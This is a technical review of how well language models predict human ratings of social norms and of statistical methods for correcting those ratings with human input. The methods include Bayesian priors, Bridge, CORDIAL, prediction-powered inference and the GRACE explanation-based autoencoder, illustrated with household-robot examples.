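Newer models are much better at predicting average ratings of ordinary human behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating to two decimal places, and averaged five answers.

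| Model | Average error (0–9 scale) | Variance explained | Participants further from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | not listed here | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 91% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 82% | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5's average error is equivalent to about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. It also explains a high share of the variance in the human ratings, which a model that gave nearly the same answer every time could not do.

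The comparison with individuals favours the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks it is fine to chew gum in class, and knows that most people disagree, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is probably true of fighting in church, but it is less plausible for a robot carrying drinks, since single raters in MANNERS-DB barely agreed with one another. A fair comparison would ask people to predict the average too, which the researchers suggest for future work.

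A starting score only needs to be close to the average human rating, and these models can get close, so it doesn't matter much whether they would beat a person. Human ratings could easily fix some of the remaining errors. For example, GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 but had a larger average error, so it followed the pattern of people's ratings better but was worse at choosing the right numbers.

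Other errors come from interpreting a scenario differently than people do. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The researchers suggest that people had hymns and prayers in mind, while the model's estimate reflected someone reading a novel. Three of the four models underrated this scenario, and all four overrated kissing at the movies.

Asking several models helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, averaging about 0.49. If the errors were equally large, averaging four models' scores would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with half if the errors were also independent.

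These results come from one country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated each society's average rating for each of 150 scenarios. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones, and the average correlation with the real pattern of differences was only 0.23 to 0.33.

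It might seem that a correction should double the models' differences to bring them up to the right size. But if $r$ is the correlation, $s_h$ the spread of the survey's averages across societies and $s_p$ the spread of the model's estimates, the best multiplier is

$$b = r\,\frac{s_h}{s_p}$$

For GPT-5, $r$ is 0.27 and the predicted differences are 0.49 times the real size, so $b$ is about $0.27/0.49 = 0.55$. The best linear correction would therefore shrink the predicted differences by nearly half, because much of the predicted pattern is wrong. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over all the scenarios. The models did better on some behaviours, especially kissing and flirting, but for most others a robot's developers would need local ratings. Prompting in the local language helped only modestly.

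When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest match. If a robot's prompt doesn't mention where the home is, the model may therefore answer roughly as it would for an American home. The models also rated behaviour lower than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Wachowiak and colleagues found the opposite, so developers can't assume that a language model's ratings will always be too high.

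Predicting how a person feels about a particular encounter with a robot seems to be harder. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot. They asked the models to rate how each person had found the conversation. The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated with people's own at 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, measured by asking whether talking to the robot had felt strange, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.67.

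Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistake engagement for comfort, since someone can talk at length with a robot and still find it odd. If the reversal is real, a correction could learn to flip the ratings. But a mistake in reversing the "strange" item would produce the same result in every model, so the finding needs repeating with other data. In a live test with four people, the robot also rated strangeness lower than they did, at 1.25 compared with 3.50 out of 5.

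The prompts in these newer studies don't include distances, so none of them tests the problem the models failed on in MANNERS-DB. In 2024, GPT-4o's scores for MANNERS-DB+ scenes, where distance does matter, had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's scores. Results from images are also mixed. In *NormAct* (2026), a model trained to name the unspoken social norm in a scene got it right in 67.3% of 550 scenarios.

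A 2026 model would very likely recognise that a person 0.53 metres away is inside a two-metre working area. It might still misjudge how much people mind a robot working that close, and whether they mind more when it is mopping than when it is carrying a tray of drinks. Testing this would require running current models on the MANNERS-DB scenes and checking whether their scores change with distance as people's do.

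## Treating the model's score as a prior

At least three designs use a language model's score as a prior, and they behave very differently when ratings are scarce, which is when a prior should help most.

*Updating* uses a prior in the strict sense. The software turns the starting score into a probability distribution over the average rating people would give, then updates that distribution as ratings come in. *Adjusting* keeps the starting score as a baseline and adds a correction learned from the gaps between earlier starting scores and human ratings. Developers can also feed the starting score into a trained network as one *input* among others, as in GRACE.

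| Design | No human ratings | A few ratings | A scene unlike any rated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Starting score | Between the starting score and the average rating | Starting score |
| Adjusting, with a penalty on large adjustments | Starting score | Starting score plus a small adjustment | Starting score, plus any part of the adjustment that applies everywhere |
| Adjusting, without a penalty | Undefined | Varies a lot with which scenes people rated | Unpredictable |
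| Input to a network | Arbitrary | Can fit the ratings and ignore the starting score | Unpredictable |

Only updating and penalised adjusting fall back on the starting score when human data runs out.

### Updating a distribution with ratings

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to vacuum and the starting score is 4.0. From earlier scenes, its developers know that the model's errors have a variance of 1.0, so the model is typically off by about a point. Three people rate this scene and give it an average of 2.0. Individual ratings have a variance of 1.5 around the average that a large group would give, so an average of three has a variance of 0.5.

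If the errors roughly follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its variance. For a starting score $s$ with error variance $v_m$, and $n$ ratings with average $\bar{h}$ and rater variance $v_r$, the updated score is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{s/v_m + n\bar{h}/v_r}{1/v_m + n/v_r} = \frac{4.0/1.0 + 2.0/0.5}{1/1.0 + 1/0.5} = 2.67$$

The model counts for $v_r/v_m = 1.5$ ratings here. It has a third of the total weight, and the three raters have the rest.

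Updating also gives the result's variance, which is one divided by the fraction's denominator, or 0.33. If the robot needs an average rating of at least 3 to go ahead, there is about a 28% chance that people's average is that high.

The formula assumes that the model's errors average out to zero. If developers know that the model overrates vacuuming by 0.8, they should subtract that first, which lowers the starting score to 3.2 and the updated score to 2.40.

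The variance of 1.0 should then describe only the scatter around that bias. If developers calculated it as the average squared error without first removing the bias, the bias accounts for 0.64 of it and scatter for only 0.36. After subtracting the bias, they should count the model's score as about four ratings, and the updated score would be 2.70.

### What an overconfident variance does

Relying on the language model's own estimate of its uncertainty can give its score too much weight. Suppose its answer implies a variance of 0.1 when the real figure is 1.0. The model's score then counts as much as 15 human ratings, and the updated score is 3.67. The calculation also gives a 99% chance that people's average is at least 3, even though the three people who rated the scene gave it an average of 2.

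Errors this large are realistic. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give each estimate a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. If the errors follow a bell curve around the estimates, even 44% coverage means the variance implied by the ranges was about eleven times too small.

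*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with rough numerical estimates, where the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time on average. Both studies used questions with factual answers, so the size of the problem could differ for social ratings.

The probabilities a model gives to the five possible scores aren't a safe substitute. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) had small open models guess the star rating of Amazon reviews and the sentiment of transcribed speech. The most likely answer had an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96. For the main model, that answer was right for 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the speech segments.

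Asking the same model many times doesn't help much either. In one test from *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models how strongly each feature in a dataset should affect an outcome such as house prices. The errors in repeated answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

Treating those 20 answers as independent would be a serious mistake. In the vacuuming example, it would cut the variance from 1.0 to 0.05, so the model would count as much as 30 ratings and the updated score would be 3.82. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging the 20 answers only reduces the variance to about 0.95.

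Developers can instead estimate the prior's variance from rated scenes. They average the squared gaps between the model's scores and the scenes' average ratings, then subtract the part due to having few raters. If the average squared gap is 1.5 and each scene has three ratings with a variance of 1.5, the part due to the raters is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, which leaves 1.0 as the prior's variance.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate more directly how many human respondents a model is worth. They have a model simulate answers to survey questions that people have already answered. For each question, they use the first $k$ simulated answers to calculate a range for the human average. As $k$ grows, the ranges narrow, and eventually too many miss the human average. The largest $k$ that avoids this is their estimate. In their illustration,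 40% of people would answer correctly but the model does so 60% of the time, and by about 18 simulated answers the range no longer includes 40%.

### When a wrong starting score hurts

Even with a sensible variance, updating can be worse than using the ratings alone. Zou and Liu give a condition for regression that also works for a single average. If the starting score is wrong by $\delta$, updating has a lower expected squared error than the ratings alone when

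$$\delta^2 < 2v_m + \frac{v_r}{n}$$

With three ratings and a prior variance of 1.0, the starting score can be wrong by up to 1.58 points before it makes the estimate worse than using the ratings alone. With the overconfident variance of 0.1, the limit is 0.84 points. In the vacuuming example, if people's true average is 2.0, the starting score is wrong by two points, so the robot would do better without it at either variance.

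The evidence from regression is mixed. Zou and Liu compared priors centred on a language model's estimates with the best standard priors centred on zero, using 20 to 50 data points. The model's estimates clearly helped on one of the four main benchmarks, reducing RMSE by 5.8%. They helped slightly on two and increased the average RMSE on the fourth. They also helped on six of 18 further problems and hurt on four. Using the data to choose the variance cut the harm from a wrong estimate by about three quarters, with harm measured against a standard zero-centred prior.

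### Learning an adjustment from other scenes

A robot will rarely have three ratings of the exact scene in front of it. In the simple form above, ratings of one scene correct only that scene's score, so developers need some way to apply them to other scenes.

The simplest way is to learn a single shift for all scenes. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the human rating and starting score for rated case $i$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, the shift $a$ minimises

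$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - s_i - a)^2 + \lambda a^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - s_i)}{n + \lambda}$$

The same three ratings average two points below the starting score. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the shift is $-6/4.5 = -1.33$ and the corrected score is 2.67, as before, so the penalty has the same effect as counting the model's score as 1.5 ratings. But the shift now also applies to other scenes, so a new scene with a starting score of 4.5 gets 3.17. This improves the new scene's score if the model overrates vacuuming everywhere, but introduces an error if the model overrates it only in crowded rooms.

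An adjustment can depend on scene features to handle such cases. If no rated scene contained a child, the penalty keeps the weight on "child present" at zero, so the child's effect on the model's original score is preserved. Without a penalty, the ratings don't determine that weight. Even a penalised adjustment can extrapolate badly on features like distance. If it adds 0.3 points per metre in scenes where people stand one to three metres away, it will add 2.7 points at nine metres, although no rating supports that.

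### Shifting and stretching

Developers can also stretch or shrink the differences between starting scores. For the best correction of this kind, the multiplier is the same as for differences between societies, and people's average $m_h$ replaces the model's average $m_p$:

$$\hat{h} = m_h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_p}\,(s - m_p)$$

Suppose people's scores average 3.0 with a spread of 0.8, and the model's scores average 3.8 with a spread of 0.5. A model score of 4.5 becomes 3.67 if the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.6, but 3.34 if it is 0.3, because a weaker correlation pulls every score closer to people's average.

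The correlation also limits how good the corrected scores can be. Their RMSE is at least

$$s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The best linear correction has 0.80 times the error of always predicting the average human judgement when $r = 0.6$, and 0.95 times when $r = 0.3$. GPT-4o's correlation on MANNERS-DB+ was 0.34, so a linear correction could have reduced the error of a constant guess by only about 6%.

A model's preferences can often agree with people's yet correlate only weakly with them. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers with people's preferences, and found 68% agreement but a correlation of 0.18. At that correlation, the best linear correction of the model's preferences has 98% of the error of a constant guess.

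A nonlinear correction, or one that uses scene features, can exceed this limit. But a correction that only changes how much weight the model gets can't fix a consistent bias. Wang and colleagues show this for a method that mixes the model's probabilities with the overall frequency of each score. Suppose the model puts all its probability on 4 when people would say 3, and 3s make up 20% of all ratings. The mixture gives 3 at most 20%, and only when the model gets no weight. To fix the bias, the correction has to move probability from 4 to 3.

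CORDIAL treats the model's score as a prior using five numbers, which control the model's certainty, the shift, the stretch, how tightly the corrected probabilities cluster, and how much weight the model gets. Its prior for the shift is centred on zero and its prior for the stretch on one, so with very few labels CORDIAL stays close to the model's answer. Wang and colleagues combine CORDIAL with several standard corrections.

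The combination had the lowest log loss (a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes) of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests with 5 to 100 labels. With 20 labels, it cut the main model's log loss from 1.34 to 0.47 on music reviews and from 5.81 to 1.33 on the speech transcripts. Much of the improvement came from making the model less certain, which alone cut the losses to 0.69 and 1.68. The model's raw probabilities were a very weak baseline, since giving all seven sentiment levels equal probability would have scored 1.95 on the transcripts.

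When labels are scarce, more flexible corrections can reverse the order of the model's answers. With 20 labels, two of these methods gave a lower prediction for the higher of two neighbouring answers in 45% to 80% of fits, compared with at most 10% for CORDIAL. A robot could then rank an action the model scored 4 below one it scored 3, only because of which few scenes people had rated. The more flexible methods did better with hundreds or thousands of labels.

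### Using the starting score as an input

A network that takes the starting score as an input is the most flexible option. It could learn to rely on the language model in empty rooms and ignore it when someone stands within a metre of the robot. But before training, its weights are random, so its output is unrelated to the starting score.

Penalising large weights doesn't fix this. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero, including the weight on the starting score, so a heavily penalised network makes little use of the language model's score and gives nearly the same score to every scene. Developers who want the penalty to pull the result toward the starting score can use the adjusting design, in which they train the network to predict the gap between human ratings and the starting score, then add its output to the starting score.

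This matters most for scenes unlike any that were rated. A network trained on living-room scenes might receive a good starting score for an office and still give a poor answer, because its training doesn't make it return to the starting score when its other inputs are unfamiliar.

### A model of the gap between human and model ratings

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (NeurIPS 2025) tests a correction of this kind in detail. All its ratings are of text written by chatbots, as are the ratings in most other evidence on correcting model ratings. None of the studies in this section tested a robot.

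Its method, called Bridge, assumes that each chatbot answer has a hidden human score $z_h$, which can be any number. Cut-offs $\alpha_k$ divide the hidden scale into the five possible ratings. The language model has its own hidden score $z_m$, which is a stretched version of the human one plus a gap that depends on features $x$ of the answer, such as its length:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \text{logistic}(\alpha_k - z_h), \qquad z_m = \beta z_h + \gamma^\top x$$

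The logistic function turns any number into a probability. To fit the model, the researchers first obtain the language model's probability for each rating and find the hidden scores and cut-offs that best reproduce those probabilities. They then use human ratings to estimate $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the human cut-offs. For a new answer, the corrected hidden score is

$$\hat{z}_h = \frac{z_m - \gamma^\top x}{\beta}$$

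For GPT-4.1, the coefficient for text length on one dataset was −0.39. An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore gets a hidden score 0.39 lower than people's ratings would suggest. If $\beta$ is 1, the correction adds 0.39 back, which raises the odds of a human rating above any given level by about 48%.

Bridge makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that each answer has a single human score, and that disagreement between raters is random noise around it. This may be reasonable for answers graded against a detailed rubric, but it fits badly with a party where one guest wants warm food and a father wants the robot to stay away from his child. Bridge also assumes that the chosen features explain the gap between model and human scores linearly.

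In a test of the second assumption, adding a squared term to simulated data raised the average error in the predicted probabilities from 0.002 to 0.045 with a moderate distortion and to 0.117 with a very large one. The error in the estimate of $\beta$ grew much more, so a correction may still predict ratings fairly well when its parameters are wrong.

#### How well the correction worked

The main experiments used six language models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and two datasets. BigGen Bench had 2,780 chatbot answers that people had rated from 1 to 5. The other dataset had 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two. The researchers fitted the correction to between 20 and 320 human labels, repeated this with ten random selections of labels, and tested it on other data.

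These tests left out the features, so on the five-point scale the correction had to learn only five numbers, the four cut-offs and $\beta$. Averaged over the six models, it beat the raw ratings on both datasets in accuracy, log loss and how well the probabilities matched actual frequencies. It also matched or beat a logistic regression that used the model's rating probabilities as inputs, with the clearest advantage on BigGen Bench. That regression, a simple version of the input design, has to learn about 20 numbers on a five-point scale, which probably explains some of the difference.

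Bridge adjusts the model's score without a penalty to keep the adjustment small. Its $\beta$ can be negative, which would reverse the order of the scores. Twenty labels were enough to avoid such problems on average in these tests, but a robot with four or five ratings from a new home would need something like the priors in CORDIAL.

#### Finding the causes of the gap

The features let the researchers estimate where people and models differed. All six models rated longer answers lower than people did, with coefficients from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the models also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text than people did. Adding the features improved predictions somewhat, but most of the gain came from the five-number version.

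Features helped modestly in these text studies, but that is weak evidence of how much scene features would help a robot, because errors about personal space depend on distance.

Finding the right features also takes many labels. When the researchers used a tenth of the BigGen Bench data, fewer than 280 ratings, they found only 14% of the differences that were significant in the full data. With half the data, they found 60%.

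The method can also attribute a change in scores to the wrong feature. In a controlled test, GPT-4o-mini stood in for the human raters, and the researchers then told it to give lower scores to answers with bold or italic text. The coefficient for bold and italic text fell from −0.26 to −1.99, as it should, but the coefficient for lists also fell, from −0.17 to −1.58. When the researchers told the model to mark down headers, the coefficient for lists fell further than the one for headers. In another test, they subtracted each feature directly from the hidden scores and recovered the change exactly, but the algebra of a linear model guarantees that result.

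For a robot, this could mean attributing low ratings to music when people gave them because the room was crowded. The correction would still work at parties, where music and crowds go together, but it would fail for someone alone listening to music. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* warns more generally that its coefficients show associations, not causes.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human ratings are needed alongside a model's, but cautions that expert ratings remain the standard for normative judgements such as safety. This caution applies to deciding whether a robot may carry soup past a child, which is partly a normative judgement.

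### Correcting an average instead of a decision

*Prediction-powered inference* also combines many model scores with a few human ratings, but it estimates an average over many cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which takes the model's average score over a large set of cases and subtracts its average error on a small set that people have rated.

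Suppose a developer wants to know how appropriate vacuuming is on average across 1,000 evening scenes. The model's average score is 3.6. People rate 50 other evening scenes, chosen at random, and on those the model averages 3.7 while people average 3.1. The estimate is

$$3.6 - (3.7 - 3.1) = 3.0$$

If the rated scenes are a random sample of the same kind of evening, this estimate has no systematic error no matter how bad the model is, though a bad model makes it less precise.

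However, this corrects only the model's average score for an action. In the earlier mopping example, the model gave a 4 to two scenes that people rated 2 and 4. Subtracting its average error of 1 gives 3 for both, which matches the average human rating but is a point off in each scene. The developer learns how people rate mopping on average, but the robot still can't use the score to decide when to mop.

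A later version, PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the model's scores matter:

$$\hat{\theta} = 3.1 + \lambda\,(3.6 - 3.7)$$

A weight of 1 gives 3.0 again, and a weight of 0 gives 3.1, the plain average of the human ratings. The best weight is higher when the model's scores follow people's ratings closely.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun et al., 2026) uses this idea to rank chatbots. With enough data, its method is never less precise than using human feedback alone, because it gives the model's judgements less weight when they are uninformative. In simulations, the method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. The paper also proves that some random sampling of human feedback has to continue unless the model is perfect.

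A robot's developers could still use these methods, for example to estimate how much a model overrates vacuuming on average and subtract that bias before updating the score for a particular scene. But an average bias from one set of scenes may be wrong for another.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction measured on one model can distort a comparison with another. Fiedler had language models judge whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly, then corrected both sets of results with error rates measured on only one of the smaller models. This worked fairly well for maths. In biology, one judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the first model than for the second, scoring 0.09 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sharing the correction in biology could make the better model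 look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

A developer who corrects the model's scores for offices with ratings from living rooms takes the same risk. The corrected scores could suggest that people mind vacuuming more at home than at work when the opposite is true, and only ratings from the offices would reveal the mistake.

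## GRACE: correcting scores with people's explanations

Corrections that learn only from ratings have to predict the same score for everyone when the scene and starting score are the same. If a guest rates carrying warm food 5 and a child's father rates it 2, the prediction can't match both ratings. GRACE, which Doğan and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025, also uses the reasons people give. If the father explains that there is a child next to the robot, GRACE can lower the score it predicts for him without changing the guest's.

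A classifier first uses the scene features to predict whether people would agree about the scene. If it predicts agreement, the robot uses the language model's scores unchanged. Otherwise, the robot needs an explanation from a person, and a neural network combines that explanation with the language model's scores.

### Sorting scenes by disagreement

To train the classifier, Doğan and colleagues first needed to label scenes by how much people disagreed about them. They calculated the variance of the ratings for each action, which gives nine variances for a scene in MANNERS-DB+. They then used K-means clustering, which looks for two central points, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that minimise the total squared distance from each scene's list of variances $V_i$ to the nearer point:

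$$\sum_i \min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \lVert V_i - c_k \rVert^2$$

Scenes closer to the low-variance point count as "certain" and the rest as "uncertain".

The researchers report an average log variance of −0.59 for certain scenes, 0.25 for uncertain scenes and −0.31 overall, which implies about two thirds of scenes are certain. If these are natural logarithms, the typical variances are about 0.55 and 1.28, so ratings in a "certain" scene still spread about 0.7 points around their average.

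Each scene gets one label for all its actions, which can hide a sharp disagreement about one of them. In a simplified case with only vacuuming and warm food, suppose the low-variance central point is (0.5, 0.6) and the high-variance one is (1.3, 1.4). In one scene, raters nearly agree about vacuuming (variance 0.2) but are split over warm food (1.5). The squared distance is 0.90 to the low-variance point and 1.22 to the high-variance point, so the scene counts as certain. The robot would then carry the warm food based on the language model's score alone, even though people disagree about that action.

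The labels are also noisy in MANNERS-DB+, which has about three raters per scene. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three raters has a standard deviation as large as the true variance, compared with about 38% of it for 15 raters. If an action's true variance were 1 in every scene, about 42% of scenes would have an estimate below 0.55 by chance, and 28% would have one above 1.28. Using nine actions reduces this noise, but probably by less than nine independent measurements would, because the same three people rate all nine.

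### Predicting which scenes people will disagree about

Doğan and colleagues trained six standard kinds of classifier to predict the labels from the scene features. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on certain scenes and its accuracy on uncertain scenes. Guessing gives 0.50. The best results were 0.64 on MANNERS-DB, from a combination of support vector machines, and 0.56 on MANNERS-DB+, from logistic regression.

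People did no better. Nine people judged whether others would agree about 100 MANNERS-DB scenes, and eleven did the same for MANNERS-DB+. Their balanced accuracies were 0.50 and 0.45, which the first version of the paper, from 2024, calls chance level.

A score of 0.56 is close to chance too. If 2,000 of 3,000 scenes are certain, and the classifier correctly labels 56% of both the certain and the uncertain scenes, the robot would ask for an explanation in 1,440 scenes. People would disagree in 560 of those, or 39%, compared with 33% if the robot asked in randomly chosen scenes. These assumptions also give an average precision of 0.55, the value the researchers report, so they are probably close to what happened.

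The final version of the paper acknowledges that such mistakes could make GRACE use the language model's score when people disagree, or ask for explanations it doesn't need. The researchers think more raters per scene would help, and point to the better results on MANNERS-DB, which has almost five times as many. They are probably right, since even a perfect predictor of real disagreement would do badly against labels based on three people. But this doesn't explain the 0.64 on MANNERS-DB, where the labels are much more reliable.

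### From a sentence to seven numbers

The network that corrects scores can't take free text as input, so the researchers turned each explanation into numbers. One of them read 100 explanations from MANNERS-DB+ and chose nine recurring categories, each with two opposite values and a neutral one. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every explanation, one category at a time, with an example of each opposite value in the prompt. The researchers kept seven categories and dropped the other two, whether people faced the robot and how noisy the room was, because too few explanations mentioned them.

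| Category | Opposite values |
|---|---|
| People's state | available or busy |
| Safety | safe or dangerous |
| Robot's direction | facing people or not |
| Working area | big or small |
| Robot's capability | capable or incapable |
| Robot's distance | far or close |
| Crowding | crowded or empty |

The opposites become 0 and 1, and anything the rater didn't mention becomes 0.5. For example, "The robot is too close to people" sets distance to 0 and the other six values to 0.5.

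To check the labels, the researcher who had chosen the categories labelled another 200 explanations by hand. Of these labels, 95.28% matched, which corresponds to 1,715 of 1,800, with nine labels per explanation. Most of the labels must be neutral, because people rarely give many reasons at once. If explanations mentioned two categories on average, answering "neutral" every time would match 78% of the labels. The 85 mismatches could affect up to 85 of the 200 explanations, so the coding is less reliable for whole explanations than for individual labels.

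The coding also discards detail. None of the seven categories is about children, so "there is a child next to the robot" would probably become "dangerous", "close" or both. The network then can't distinguish concern for a child from concern for the carpet.

### One network with two modes

The correcting network is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. GRACE uses a conditional autoencoder, in which an extra input of 0 or 1 selects which of two tasks the network performs.

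| Mode | Scores in | Explanation in | Values the network should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction (0) | The language model's nine scores | The person's, as seven numbers | The person's nine scores and explanation |
| Explanation (1) | The person's nine scores | Seven values of 0.5 | The person's nine scores and explanation |

Separate layers process the scores and the explanation. Shared layers then combine and compress them into 32 numbers, which matching layers expand into nine scores and seven explanation values. Despite its name, the network is only partly an autoencoder, because it copies just one of its two inputs. In correction mode it has to copy the explanation and predict the scores, and in explanation mode it has to copy the scores and predict the explanation.

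With $h$ for the person's scores, $e$ for the coded explanation and hats for the network's outputs, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.6 \cdot \text{MSE}(h, \hat{h}) + 0.4 \cdot \text{BCE}(e, \hat{e})$$

MSE is the mean squared error. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which for each explanation value equals

$$-\big[e \log \hat{e} + (1-e)\log(1-\hat{e})\big]$$

For a neutral value of 0.5, this can't fall below about 0.69 even when the output is exactly right. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore don't show how much scores and explanations each contribute to the total loss.

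The network does not receive the scene features, so its only information about the room comes from the language model's nine scores and the explanation. Like other networks that take starting scores as inputs, it has no rule for reverting to those scores.

### One scene in both directions

Doğan and colleagues show one scene in which the robot faces a crowd standing close to it. The person's scores were 1 for vacuuming and mopping; 2 for small objects, large objects and picking things up; 4 for warm food, cold food and drinks; and 5 for starting a conversation.

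The robot first gets nine starting scores for this scene from the language model, using Zhang and Soh's method. The researchers don't publish these scores, so suppose they include 3.2 for vacuuming and 3.6 for carrying drinks.

If the classifier labels the scene "uncertain", the robot asks someone nearby for their view. In this example, they answer that the robot is too close to everyone. GPT-4o-mini turns this answer into a distance value of 0 and six other values of 0.5. The network takes these seven numbers, the nine starting scores and a mode value of 0, and produces nine corrected scores. During training, it would learn from this example to lower the score for vacuuming toward 1 and raise the score for drinks slightly toward 4. The person mentioned only distance, so the network has to learn from other raters that people who complain about distance tend to mind vacuuming more than drinks.

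In explanation mode, the researchers gave the network the person's nine scores and a neutral explanation. Its strongest outputs were that the robot was close (0.73), the scene was crowded (0.72) and the robot was facing people (0.68). All three matched the picture, although the network received no scene features.

The researchers label these outputs as probabilities, but they don't give the chance that a person would offer that reason. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average coded value, and unmentioned categories count as 0.5. An output of $p$ for "close" therefore means

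$$P(\text{close}) - P(\text{far}) = 2p - 1$$

At 0.73 the difference is 0.46. If nobody with these scores would call the robot far away, the network predicts that 46% of these people would complain that the robot is close and the rest wouldn't mention distance.

In another scene, someone is lying on a sofa. The person rating the scene gave vacuuming a 2 and mopping a 5, so noise seems the most likely concern, but none of the seven categories covers noise. The network's best explanations were that people were unavailable (0.72), that the robot was capable (0.62) and that it wasn't facing anyone (0.57). Only the first helps explain the low score for vacuuming, and none explains why mopping was acceptable. At 0.57, the expected difference between "not facing" and "facing" is only 0.14.

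Doğan and colleagues present three such scenes, chosen at random from test data. They don't report how often the network's explanation matched the one the person had written, although they could check this with the dataset.

### How much explanations improved the scores

The main test covers nearly all of MANNERS-DB+ and compares each prediction with one person's rating. All ratings of the same picture went into the same data split, so the networks never trained on a test scene.

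| Predictor | RMSE | PCC | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's uncorrected scores | 1.37 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Network trained on scene features | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

GRACE's mean squared error is 17% lower than that of the network trained directly on ratings. But only GRACE receives explanations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model's scores.

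A second set of tests compares corrections with and without explanations. For these tests, the researchers removed answers whose explanations fit none of the categories. They report the following results for plain autoencoders and GRACE.

| Language model | PCC before correction (full dataset) | Without explanations: RMSE, PCC, CCC | With explanations: RMSE, PCC, CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.25 | 1.22, 0.45, 0.42 | 1.08, 0.56, 0.52 |
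| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 1.28, 0.34, 0.32 | 1.09, 0.55, 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 1.23, 0.44, 0.40 | 1.08, 0.56, 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 | 1.22, 0.46, 0.42 | 1.08, 0.57, 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 1.21, 0.47, 0.43 | 1.09, 0.57, 0.52 |

Explanations improved the results for every language model by far more than the variation between test runs, which was about 0.01 in RMSE. With GPT-4o, they cut the mean squared error by 19%. A version of GRACE that randomly corrupted some of the input during training performed about the same.

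Correction without explanations had a slightly higher PCC than direct training (0.47 against 0.42), but its result comes from a smaller sample, while direct training's comes from the full dataset. GRACE scored higher on the smaller sample than on the full one, by 0.05 in PCC and 0.04 in CCC. If the plain autoencoder, which corrects scores without explanations, gained as much from the smaller sample, its PCC and CCC on the full dataset would be 0.42 and 0.39, the same as direct training's. This adjustment is probably too large, because GRACE also benefits from having a usable explanation for every answer in the smaller sample. Correction without explanations therefore seems to roughly match direct training and may be a little better.

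### Did the language model's scores help?

After correction with explanations, the results for all five language models are within 0.02 of one another on every measure. Llama 3.1 8B started with a PCC of 0.15 and GPT-4o with 0.34, but their corrected PCCs differ by only 0.02. This suggests that the final results depend little on the quality of the starting scores.

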